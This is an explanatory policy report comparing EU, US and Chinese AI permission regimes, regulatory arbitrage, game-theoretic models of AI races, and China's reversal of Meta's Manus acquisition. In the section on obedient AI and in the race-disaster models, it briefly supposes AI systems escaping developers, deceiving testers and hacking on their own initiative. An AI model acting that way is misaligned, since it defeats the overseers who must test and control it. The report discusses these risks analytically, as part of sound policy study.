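# Regulatory arbitrage and arms-race pressure when countries set different conditions for AI

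## What governments require before AI may be built, released or exported

A permissioning regime is the set of approvals, registrations, licences and conditions that a government attaches to building, releasing, exporting or owning artificial intelligence. The European Union, the United States and China have each assembled one in the past few years, with different requirements for companies. A company that finds one regime too slow or too costly may try to move to another. A government that sees companies leaving or a rival catching up may stop companies from leaving, cut the rival off from technology, or loosen its own rules to move faster.

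### Five things a government can control

Governments can set conditions on a model's training, public release, use and export, on the export of the chips it runs on, and on foreign ownership of the company that develops it.

Training means running data through a model on large numbers of chips until it performs well. Governments rarely require developers to get permission before training a model, though some set conditions. Article 7 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires companies that offer such services to train on data and base models from lawful sources. Article 2 exempts anyone who develops the technology without offering it to the public in China. The measures therefore don't apply to a Chinese laboratory, whatever the size of the model it trains, until it offers a service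 to the public there.

China does require permission for release. Companies, including foreign ones, must register large language models and generative AI services before the public can use them. Apple obtained approval for its Apple Intelligence features on iPhones in July 2026 and registration for tablets and laptops in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). The national register listed 1,245 services at the end of October, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Local authorities had registered another 955 applications that run on models already on the list.

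The EU regulates use more heavily than the other two. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned certain practices, including social scoring. In March 2026, both the Council and the European Parliament backed a further ban on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented, according to Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (University of Turku).

The United States controls AI exports mainly through chip licences. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-licensing office, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is about the output of 750 Nvidia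 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Bureau also used the rule to delete the separate control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A government can also decide who may own an AI company. Beijing did so when it blocked the sale of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

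### Permission before, penalties after

Apple could not switch on its AI features in China until a regulator had registered them. The legal basis for this prior approval is Article 17 of China's 2023 measures. It requires providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, according to the translation on CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law.

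Other rules let a company proceed without prior approval but expose it to punishment later if it does not comply. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content* (2025) require providers to label synthetic text, images and video both visibly and in the file's data. Officials do not approve each picture in advance, but in 2026 the regulator sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

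Some proposals mix the two. Under the American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 10 November 2026, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a model, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations in order to deploy. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, so the wait would have a known limit.

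Whether a country requires prior approval or penalizes breaches afterwards matters to a company deciding where to operate. Prior approval delays even harmless products, and in a fast-moving industry a delay of a few months can erase a company's lead. A penalty costs the company money only if someone catches a breach and the government can enforce the penalty through the company's staff, assets or customers on its territory.

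### Regulatory arbitrage, and the rules that stop it

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to locate a company, its staff, its computers or its money so that less demanding rules apply. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, compares this to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, in another jurisdiction. He warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to countries with fewer restrictions, though he names no company that has done so.

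A better-documented case concerns chips. As the United States tightened controls on sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in data centres in nearby countries without moving abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the November rule as a response to that trade. The Bureau now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited the practice, which surprised many of the companies involved.

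Whether arbitrage works depends on what triggers the rule. A location-based rule binds a company because it operates in the country, so the company can avoid it by moving, just as a bar owner can avoid a city's midnight closing time by reopening outside the city limits.

A market-based rule binds any company that sells in the country, wherever the company operates. A toy sold in France must pass the same safety test whether it was made in Denmark or Vietnam, so the maker can't avoid the test by moving its factory and would have to give up its French customers. The AI Act works partly this way. *The New Rules of AI* (2025), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the Act can bind companies with no physical presence in Europe. China's 2023 measures also work partly this way, since they cover services to the public within China. According to the summary in *Interim Measures for the Management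 of Generative AI Services*, Article 20 lets the government act against foreign services that break them.

An exit control stops a company, its technology, its staff or its money from leaving the country. For example, the owner of an old master painting may be free to display or sell it within the country but still need the culture ministry's consent to ship it abroad. An export control is similar. It requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology to foreigners, but it need not stop the company itself from moving. Nvidia can open an office in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to send its chips there.

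### Terms for the rivalry between states

Governments worry about whole AI stacks as well as single companies. An AI stack is the chips, data centres, models and services that a country's or bloc's AI depends on. Containment is a policy of holding back a rival's stack by denying it chips, models, capital or staff.

American chip licensing is the obvious candidate for the label "containment". Lawyers at Morrison Foerster see it as a long-term effort, begun in October 2022, to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier models (the most capable of the day), for civilian as well as military uses. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the narrower aims of preventing circumvention and protecting national security while promoting American technology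 abroad. The policy also permits some sales to China by design. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then.

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe, so the other responds in kind, even when both want peace. In AI, one such step might be a chip embargo. The state imposing it regards it as defensive, but it gives the other side a reason to build its own chips faster.

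A regime is capped if the law limits the scale or capability of the AI that may be built, and uncapped otherwise. A country that required driving licences but set no speed limits would have an uncapped regime for cars. By this definition, the EU, the United States and China are all uncapped at home. The American chip threshold restricts how much computing certain foreigners may rent without a licence, but it does not limit how large an AI American developers may build.

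### The European Union, the United States and China compared

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the American regime market-driven, the European one rights-oriented and the Chinese one state-led. According to Sun, a researcher at the University of Turku, Wenlong Li objects that these categories hide the gap between written law and its enforcement. Li's objection matters most for the American column of the table, which shows the position in early December 2026.

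| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale, from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. General-purpose models carry duties but need no approval. | Exports of advanced chips to listed countries, and to data centres anywhere that do large-scale work for companies from embargoed countries. Federal law asks for no permission to train or release a model. | Generative AI services for the public need registration before launch. Research that never reaches the public does not. |
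| Who grants it | The provider assesses most high-risk systems itself; outside bodies assess some. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models. | The Bureau of Industry and Security, for chips. In the voluntary review of new models, the NSA's director decides which ones count. | The Cyberspace Administration of China; its local counterparts for applications on registered models. |
| Is it binding? | Yes, though the high-risk duties do not yet apply. | Chip licences, yes. The pre-release review and the September accord, no. | Yes. |
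| What is the penalty? | Under Article 99 of the AI Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices; less for other breaches. | For chips, loss of future exports or a place on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. For the review, none in the order. California can fine developers up to $1 million under its own law, SB 53. | Penalties that rise with the harm under the amended Cybersecurity Law, which also allows asset freezes against foreign entities. |

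The penalties differ greatly in size. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 7% is €1.4 billion, more than a thousand times California's $1 million. Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out*, the source for the Chinese entry, gives no sums. Chinese regulators' strongest means of enforcement may be the registration itself, since a service cannot lawfully be offered to the Chinese public without it.

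US law does not require government review of AI models before release. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Whether review is voluntary in practice is disputed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) comes from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group hostile to the administration, but a writer at another think tank reached much the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had still not published its review framework by mid-October,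 so outsiders cannot check whether the system amounts to licensing.

The American column is also the most likely to change. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that one house is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI safety bill, to add audit and disclosure duties. China has no dedicated AI statute and no consensus on whether it needs one, as the law firm Chang Tsi & Partners notes in *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026). It regulates AI through ministerial measures and more general laws.

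### If every AI system did what its owner wanted

Governments give two kinds of reason for these requirements. One is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developer or owner did not intend. The other is that somebody will use an obedient system against them. We can see how much of the conflict between countries comes from the second by assuming that every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

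If AI models were always obedient, there would be no loss of control. No model would escape its developer, deceive its testers or break into a computer on its own initiative, but a rival could still gain an advantage from AI. An obedient model that finds holes in software would find them for a foreign intelligence service as readily as for a bank's security team. Obedient models could also plan military operations or help one country's firms undercut another's. Of the risk categories in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as the Center for American Progress summarises them, misuse and systemic risks such as mass job displacement would remain, while most malfunctions would disappear.

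Much of the existing law would survive too. The June order selects models for review by their cyber capabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it reflects a continuing shift in federal attention from AI safety, in the sense of aligning systems with human values, to security. China's ban on content that incites subversion concerns what people might do with a chatbot that works as they wish. The September accord would lose more of its purpose. Six American companies promised in it to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, among other things, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

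Often a single measure serves both fears, and its text doesn't show which one moved the government. Testing a model for hacking skill before release makes sense whether the worry is a thief or the model itself. Exemptions can reveal more about the motive. The November chip rule added a licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, then waived it for recipients with American headquarters that meet reporting conditions, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The waiver depends on where a company has its headquarters, as one would expect if the fear is of a rival. The rule also sets no safety test for the models that run on those chips, which weakens the argument that Washington supervises American companies better and so trusts them to keep a dangerous model in check.

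## How unequal rules move companies and alarm governments: two worked models

Two small models explain much of what companies and governments do when rules differ between countries. In the company model, a company decides whether to obey a strict rule, move away from it or give up the market. In the bloc model, two groups of countries each decide whether to limit the AI that may be built on their territory. Both models use numbers chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

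### A company that can comply, move or withdraw

Suppose a company makes a profit of R = 300 (in millions of dollars, say) from customers in a strict country, before compliance costs. Following the country's rules would cost C = 100. Moving to a laxer country would cost M = 40, including new premises, legal fees and the loss of staff who refuse to move.

If the rule is location-based, the company can move abroad and keep selling to the same customers. Moving leaves it with 300 − 40 = 260, while staying and complying leaves it with 300 − 100 = 200, so it moves. Under a location-based rule, any such company moves when the cost of complying, C, exceeds the cost of moving, M. R doesn't affect the decision, because the company keeps its customers either way.

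A market-based rule applies to any company that sells in the country, wherever the company is based. Moving would now leave 300 − 100 − 40 = 160, which is worse than staying. The company could avoid the 100 only by giving up sales in the country, which would lose it the whole 300. It therefore complies, and would withdraw only if C exceeded R.

An exit control works by raising M. If the government demands taxes, approvals or forfeited assets worth another 80 from a departing company, M rises to 120 and moving leaves only 180. The company then stays even under a location-based rule, as it would with any increase above 60. The control doesn't affect companies that were never inside the country, though, and a founder who expects it may set up elsewhere from the start.

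A government can also be stricter with a market-based rule. It loses this company only once compliance costs more than 300, compared with 40 under a location-based rule. That higher limit depends on the size of the market. In a small country where the company earns only 60, a market-based rule costing 100 would drive the product out, so a rule that works for the European Union might fail in Iceland.

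### How governments respond when companies leave

The company model holds the government still. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, let it react. They describe a game, in the game theorist's sense of a situation where each player's best choice depends on what the others do, and it has three steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate a technology. If it does, it normally starts with conduct on its own territory, where it has police, staff and information.
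2. Companies comply, withdraw or evade the rule by regulatory arbitrage, still hoping to serve customers in the strict country.
3. The government puts up with the evasion or extends its rule to conduct abroad.

The game can end in four ways. The government may never regulate, because it thinks the technology is harmless or enforcement is too expensive. Companies may comply. Some may comply while others evade the rules and the government cannot stop them. Or companies may leave the market, as Google and Meta left China.

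Google Books is their clearest example of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and also offered the service to readers in Europe. European copyright law is location-based, so it did not apply to the scanning. An AI developer that trains a model on copyrighted text in one country and sells it in another does something very similar.

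The US government took the last step with the CLOUD Act of 2018. An American appeals court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in European data centres to the FBI. Congress responded by requiring US-based companies to produce data under a warrant or subpoena wherever it is stored, so they could no longer avoid handing it over by moving it to a server abroad.

Lancieri and colleagues think that evasion is fairly rare even among companies that deliver digital goods, partly because companies expect governments to respond in this way. In the company model, suppose the company believes there is a probability q that the government will switch to a market-based rule after the company moves. Moving is then worth 260 without the switch and 160 with it, or 260 − 100q on average. This beats the 200 from staying only if q is below 0.6. If q is higher, the company will stay and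 comply, even though compliance costs more than twice as much as moving.

When companies can choose among several governments, they can also influence the rules. A company that saves by moving can share those savings with its new host country through jobs, salaries and exports, which gives the government there a reason to keep the rules light. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and as more arrived, it had more reason to please them. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. In the company model, a host country that wants the company badly enough could pay the whole 40.

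Differences in national rules can lead to four outcomes worldwide. Countries may tolerate one another's different rules, as they do in consumer protection. They may harmonise their rules, as they partly did for merger review. Companies may follow one large market's strict rule everywhere, which is known as the Brussels effect. Or each country may insist on its own rules even if products get worse or disappear. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly this fourth outcome, with occasional agreements among allies, because governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security.

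Their claim that evasion is rare is a judgment, because they support it with well-chosen examples and don't count how often companies comply, move or leave. They also expected access to data to replace chips as the main bottleneck in AI development, but the American chip rule of November 2026 suggests that the US government, at least, still regards chips as the resource to withhold.

### The race to the bottom

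If governments compete for companies by loosening their rules, they may all end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted, which is called a race to the bottom. In the company model, the strict country can keep its company by cutting C from 100 to just under 40. If the laxer country then offers a subsidy that lowers M to 20, the strict country must cut C again to keep the company.

The classic case is American corporate law. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Changing states takes only paperwork and a shareholder vote, so M is close to zero. Many large companies have chosen Delaware, which earns a good part of its budget from the fees. William Cary argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that Delaware had won by favouring managers over shareholders, and that other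 states had then weakened their own shareholder protections. Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that investors pay less for shares with poor legal protection, so states have reason to offer good law.

Everyone agrees that companies moved, but the data have not settled whether the law got worse. Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere, which supports Winter's view. Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found the advantage only among smaller companies and only until the mid-1990s.

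Winter's argument also requires that the people at risk set the price. Shareholders can pay less for shares in a badly governed company, but someone living downwind of a chemical plant can't negotiate a price for the risk, and neither can a hospital attacked with somebody else's AI model. For this reason, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect AI companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers.

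Pollution rules are therefore the better comparison, and they have produced a weaker race than one might fear. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues' review of the American evidence, *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (1995), found little sign of large damage to competitiveness. For most manufacturers, pollution control was a small share of costs and a factory was expensive to move, so C was usually below M. There was still a small amount of movement. Levinson and Taylor's *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008) found that American net imports from Canada and Mexico grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most.

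Competition can also raise standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel described how California's strict limits on car emissions spread, with help from carmakers that already had to meet them and didn't want rivals selling dirtier cars elsewhere. Askell and colleagues cite research in which competition between regulators increased regulation.

For AI the record is short. Lancieri and colleagues see the start of a race to the bottom in the push against privacy protection and AI safety laws. They cite the 2024 veto of a California AI bill, which came after technology companies warned about losing the innovation race. They also read President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded AI safety measures, as inviting companies to shift operations to the United States. But California now has another AI safety law, SB 53, and at the end of 2026 Congress was working on a bill that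 would give developers more duties. Talk of competition certainly accompanied deregulation, but it is harder to show that a government loosened a rule because a particular company would otherwise have left.

### Two blocs that can cap or race

In this model, two blocs each choose either to cap the AI that may be built on their territory or to race without a cap. Every AI system does what its owner wants, so no payoff includes an AI disaster. Racing is still expensive, and if both blocs race, each faces a rival armed with powerful, obedient AI. The table gives one bloc's payoffs, and the other bloc's mirror them.

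| | Rival caps | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This bloc caps** | 3 | 1 |
| **This bloc races** | 2.5 | 2 |

Both blocs do best when both cap. If the rival caps, a bloc gets 3 by capping and 2.5 by racing, so it prefers to cap. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and only 1 by capping, so it prefers to race. So when both cap or both race, neither bloc gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call such a stable combination of choices a Nash equilibrium, and they call this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt that the other will turn up.

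What a bloc does depends on how far it trusts the other. Let p be the probability it gives to the rival's capping. The expected payoffs are:

- cap: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- race: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Capping is better when 1 + 2p exceeds 2 + 0.5p, which means p > 2/3. A bloc that thinks its rival is 60% likely to cap (p = 0.6) will race, even though it would prefer that both cap.

Regulatory arbitrage makes this worse. Suppose a bloc caps alone and its AI companies leave, taking their staff and tax payments, so that its payoff falls from 1 to 0. Capping is now worth 3p, and it beats racing only if 3p > 2 + 0.5p, or p > 0.8. A bloc 75% confident that its rival will cap would have capped before but will now race. It will race even if no company would leave, as long as its government expects them to.

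Where the companies go also matters. If they settle in the rival bloc and raise its payoff for racing alone from 2.5 to 3, that bloc no longer gains anything by capping, even if it is certain the other bloc will cap. If it is any less certain, it races.

In the company model, companies leave a country that caps alone if the cap is location-based and C exceeds M. An exit control that kept them at home would hold that country's payoff at 1 and the threshold at two thirds, so a government might block exits to make restraint viable. Its rival may instead see the control as preparation for a race, since a government preparing to race would also want to keep its companies.

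If the payoff from racing against a capper rises to 4, perhaps because a lead in AI would bring lasting military superiority, racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, which is always 1 more than capping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each bloc races whatever it believes about the other, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 by capping. Reassurance doesn't help, because a bloc that knew its rival would cap would still do better by racing, so only a change in the payoffs can help.

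### What makes restraint easier

Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, analysed the same kind of choice facing AI companies, which can develop their systems responsibly (cooperate) or cut corners (defect). As with the blocs above, a company cooperates when it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting. Five things make cooperation more likely: more trust that the other company will cooperate, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other's cooperation, and a worse result if both defect.

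Trust corresponds to p in the bloc model, and the rest correspond to its four payoffs. Starting from the original table, a half-point change in any one payoff that favors capping lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half. The change could raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 3.5 or for capping alone from 1 to 1.5, or lower the payoff for racing alone from 2.5 to 2 or for mutual racing from 2 to 1.5. Governments therefore have some choice of method. An agreement to compensate a bloc that caps and is cheated could do as much as a penalty on the bloc that cheats.

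Repetition also helps cooperation, because players who will meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection. Askell and colleagues therefore expect a single-round model to make cooperation look harder than it is. They also compare two industry self-regulation programmes, and report that the American nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care. One likely reason is that the nuclear body is backed by a government regulator that can impose sanctions. This is discouraging for rival blocs, which have no regulator above them.

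### Adding an AI disaster

Most formal work on AI races includes the risk of an AI disaster, which the bloc model leaves out. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a reason to finish first, if necessary by skimping on safety precautions, and skimping can cause a disaster. The paper works out the equilibrium, which is the level of precaution each team takes given what the others are doing.

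More teams can increase the danger, and so can more enmity between them, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill in developing the AI. More surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, since a team may discover that the race is close and that taking more risk could win it. The bloc model concerns knowledge of a rival's intentions instead. A bloc confident in its rival's restraint is more likely to cap, because holding back can be safer when the rival does too.

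The bloc model can also include the risk of disaster. Suppose that if one or both blocs race, each bloc has an expected loss of 1 from AI that escapes control. The payoff for mutual restraint is still 3, but the payoffs fall to 1.5 for racing against a capper, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for capping alone. The threshold drops from two thirds to two fifths. In the version with a temptation payoff of 4, an expected loss of 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt with a threshold of one half.

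So a disaster that would hit both sides gives them a reason for restraint that is missing when AI is obedient. A bloc that fears only its rival's success can hope to escape the loss by winning the race, but winning would not protect it from a loss of control over AI. Making AI systems reliably obedient would remove that danger and, with it, one of the better arguments for capping. The restraint also depends on governments believing the danger is real. A government that puts the risk near zero will behave as in the original table, even if it is wrong.

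*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result in more detail. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or to pause. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. If the harm is ten times that value, the expected loss is 1.5 times the value of winning.

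Four situations follow, depending mainly on how bad the states think a loss of control would be and how far apart they are in capability:

| Situation | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Harmony | Both pause, because the feared catastrophe outweighs any gain from racing. |
| Trust | Both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone. |
| Preemption | Both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level. |
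| Subversion | The leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it. |

The original bloc model falls under trust, and the prisoner's dilemma under preemption. Subversion can't arise in the bloc model, where the two sides are identical. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller, or when there is some doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

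The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. The paper describes the room for a moratorium as limited at present but growing as concern spreads.

### What the models leave out

The bloc model treats a government as one player whose rules take effect as written. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) gives regulators interests of their own. In its baseline model, a regulator receives funding whenever people adopt AI, whether or not it enforces the rules, and enforcement costs it money, so it always does better by not enforcing, however severe the penalty for breaking the rules. The problem eases if governments reward regulators for catching offenders, or if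 users can see which regulators enforce the rules and refuse to trust AI supervised by the others.

If enforcement is weak, the company in the company model can also stay and ignore the rule. With a one in ten chance of a fine of 500, it would pay 50 on average, half the cost of compliance. It would still rather move when M is 40, but an exit control might then lead it to stay and break the rule, when the government had hoped it would comply.

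The company model also counts compliance only as a loss. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer who is more optimistic than society about the risks of its product. Under their best policy, the regulator first allows release or orders a limited test, then uses the results to decide whether the product may go on general sale. The test holds the developer back, but the information it gives the public may be worth more than the delay. But their model covers only one country. If an optimistic developer could easily move to another, it might prefer to skip the test.

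The model above also leaves out time. According to *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on dangerous technology races, many race models are static and have a known endpoint. Real competition in AI may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. The draft also emphasises the gap between leader and laggard. A leader can sometimes obtain restraint by sharing part of its technology where paying the laggard would fail, but under some conditions this works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. The model's blocs are always level and have nothing to trade. They can't adopt a partial cap, check whether the other is cheating or attack its data centres before it pulls ahead.

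The most important assumption is that coming first is worth a great deal. Askell and colleagues admit that this may be false, since companies that arrive late can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) goes further and argues that the United States and China are not in a race and that racing would not be worthwhile. The White House took the opposite view in its 2025 AI plan, "Winning the Race". If both governments accepted Arbel and Tokson's argument and cut their estimate of the gain from racing alone from 2.5 to 2, each would need only an even chance that the other would hold back before imposing its own cap.

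## Manus: a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and whose sale Beijing blocked

Manus is an AI agent, a program that does tasks with little supervision, such as browsing the web and writing reports. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, started in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself that December to Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Four months later Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale. The rules that affected the company governed who could finance and own it, and had little to do with whether its product was safe.

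### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong, who had already built software tools in Wuhan, founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. Its engineers developed the early version of Manus, and Xiao still held 28% of the company in early 2025, according to Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023. Press reports also mention a Cayman Islands holding company, which Chambers could not verify. The founders therefore had a foreign company about two years before they moved their staff.

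They released Manus to invited users in March 2025, and it grew quickly. In April or May, Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board. The press put the company's value at about $500 million.

Benchmark's investment brought the company to the US Treasury's attention. Since 2 January 2025, an American rule has restricted US investment in chips, quantum technology and some kinds of AI in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. The law firm Withers explains in *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) that the rule bans the most sensitive investments and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others after they close. Investors can't ask for clearance in advance, so they must judge for themselves whether a deal is lawful. If they get it wrong, they risk civil penalties, or criminal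 ones for wilful breaches.

Manus moved to Singapore almost immediately after the Treasury asked questions about Benchmark's investment, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). The move could not undo any breach Benchmark had already committed. But the rule targets investment in China, so a company that had left China might be able to take American money in future.

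Accounts differ on why Manus moved. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes the move as a way around the American rule. Critics mentioned in The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover* thought the founders had moved to make an acquisition easier. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou (2026) sees a common pattern among Chinese start-ups, which go abroad for foreign capital and for looser rules on exporting technology and moving data. The founders may have had all of these motives, but the timing best fits avoiding the American rule.

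Accounts also differ on how many staff relocated. Chambers, relying on media reports, says most of the China-based employees did. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, says the company cut its domestic team drastically and kept only core technical staff. In December 2025 Manus reported 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, but that total includes anyone it hired after the move.

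Manus also stopped serving China. It reportedly deleted its Chinese social media accounts and blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website. This took it outside China's registration rules for public AI services but meant giving up its Chinese customers.

Beijing reportedly approved the move to Singapore. If so, the authorities did not object to a Chinese AI company leaving, at least while its founders still controlled it.

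### The sale to Meta and the order to undo it

Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which most reports put at about $2 billion and some at $2.5 billion. Even the lower figure was four times Manus's reported value in the spring. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that it would wind down Manus's remaining operations in China.

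Sources disagree on whether the sale closed. Zhou calls it a "proposed acquisition", while the American law firm O'Melveny dates the closing to December 2025 in *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Either way, the takeover had largely happened by the time Beijing acted to reverse it. Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and investors including the Chinese technology company Tencent had received their share of the proceeds, according to the Straits Times report.

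China's Commerce Ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would review whether the deal complied with rules including those on technology exports and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026).

In late March *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China for the time being. Chambers stresses that the newspaper described this as guidance, not a formal exit ban, and that the Commerce Ministry said on 2 April it was not aware of the matter. Semafor and *Hindustan Times*, however, say the founders were barred from leaving.

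On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, announced that its investment-review office had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports the decision in one sentence and gives no reasons. The companies could not appeal, because Chinese law makes these decisions final. According to Withers, this was the first time China had publicly blocked a foreign acquisition on these grounds since its current review rules took effect in 2021.

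### How China reached a sale between two foreign companies

China's security review covers indirect as well as direct foreign investment in the country, so it could apply even though the deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. In sectors such as key technologies and important internet services, a foreign investor must file for review before taking control of a business. Control includes a strong influence over the business's staff, finances or technology, even with less than half the shares.

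The review has up to three stages, lasting 15, 30 and 60 working days, so all three take about five months, or longer if the office extends the last one. The office can then clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. Many investors had not bothered to file. Withers explains that the rules set no specific penalty for not filing, and that the worst the office could do was order the parties to restore the business to its earlier state. Zhou adds that a company may also suffer credit-related sanctions. According to commentary that Withers cites, nobody filed the Manus deal for review.

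Chambers offers a plausible account of the legal reasoning. The decision refers to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than the Singapore company. The project had begun in Beijing with Chinese engineers, and its product, technology and core team changed little after the move. On this view, Meta had indirectly acquired a Chinese project, wherever the shares were registered. Zhou calls the principle "substance over form". The decision set out no test, so it remains unclear how much of a connection to China is enough.

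The United States had already treated TikTok in much the same way. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is registered in the Cayman Islands, but Congress, concerned about its ties to China, required it to sell control of TikTok's American business or lose access to the market. ByteDance's stake fell below 20% in early 2026. The main difference, as Chambers points out, was procedural. The American government published its reasons, and ByteDance could challenge the law in court, though it lost at the Supreme Court.

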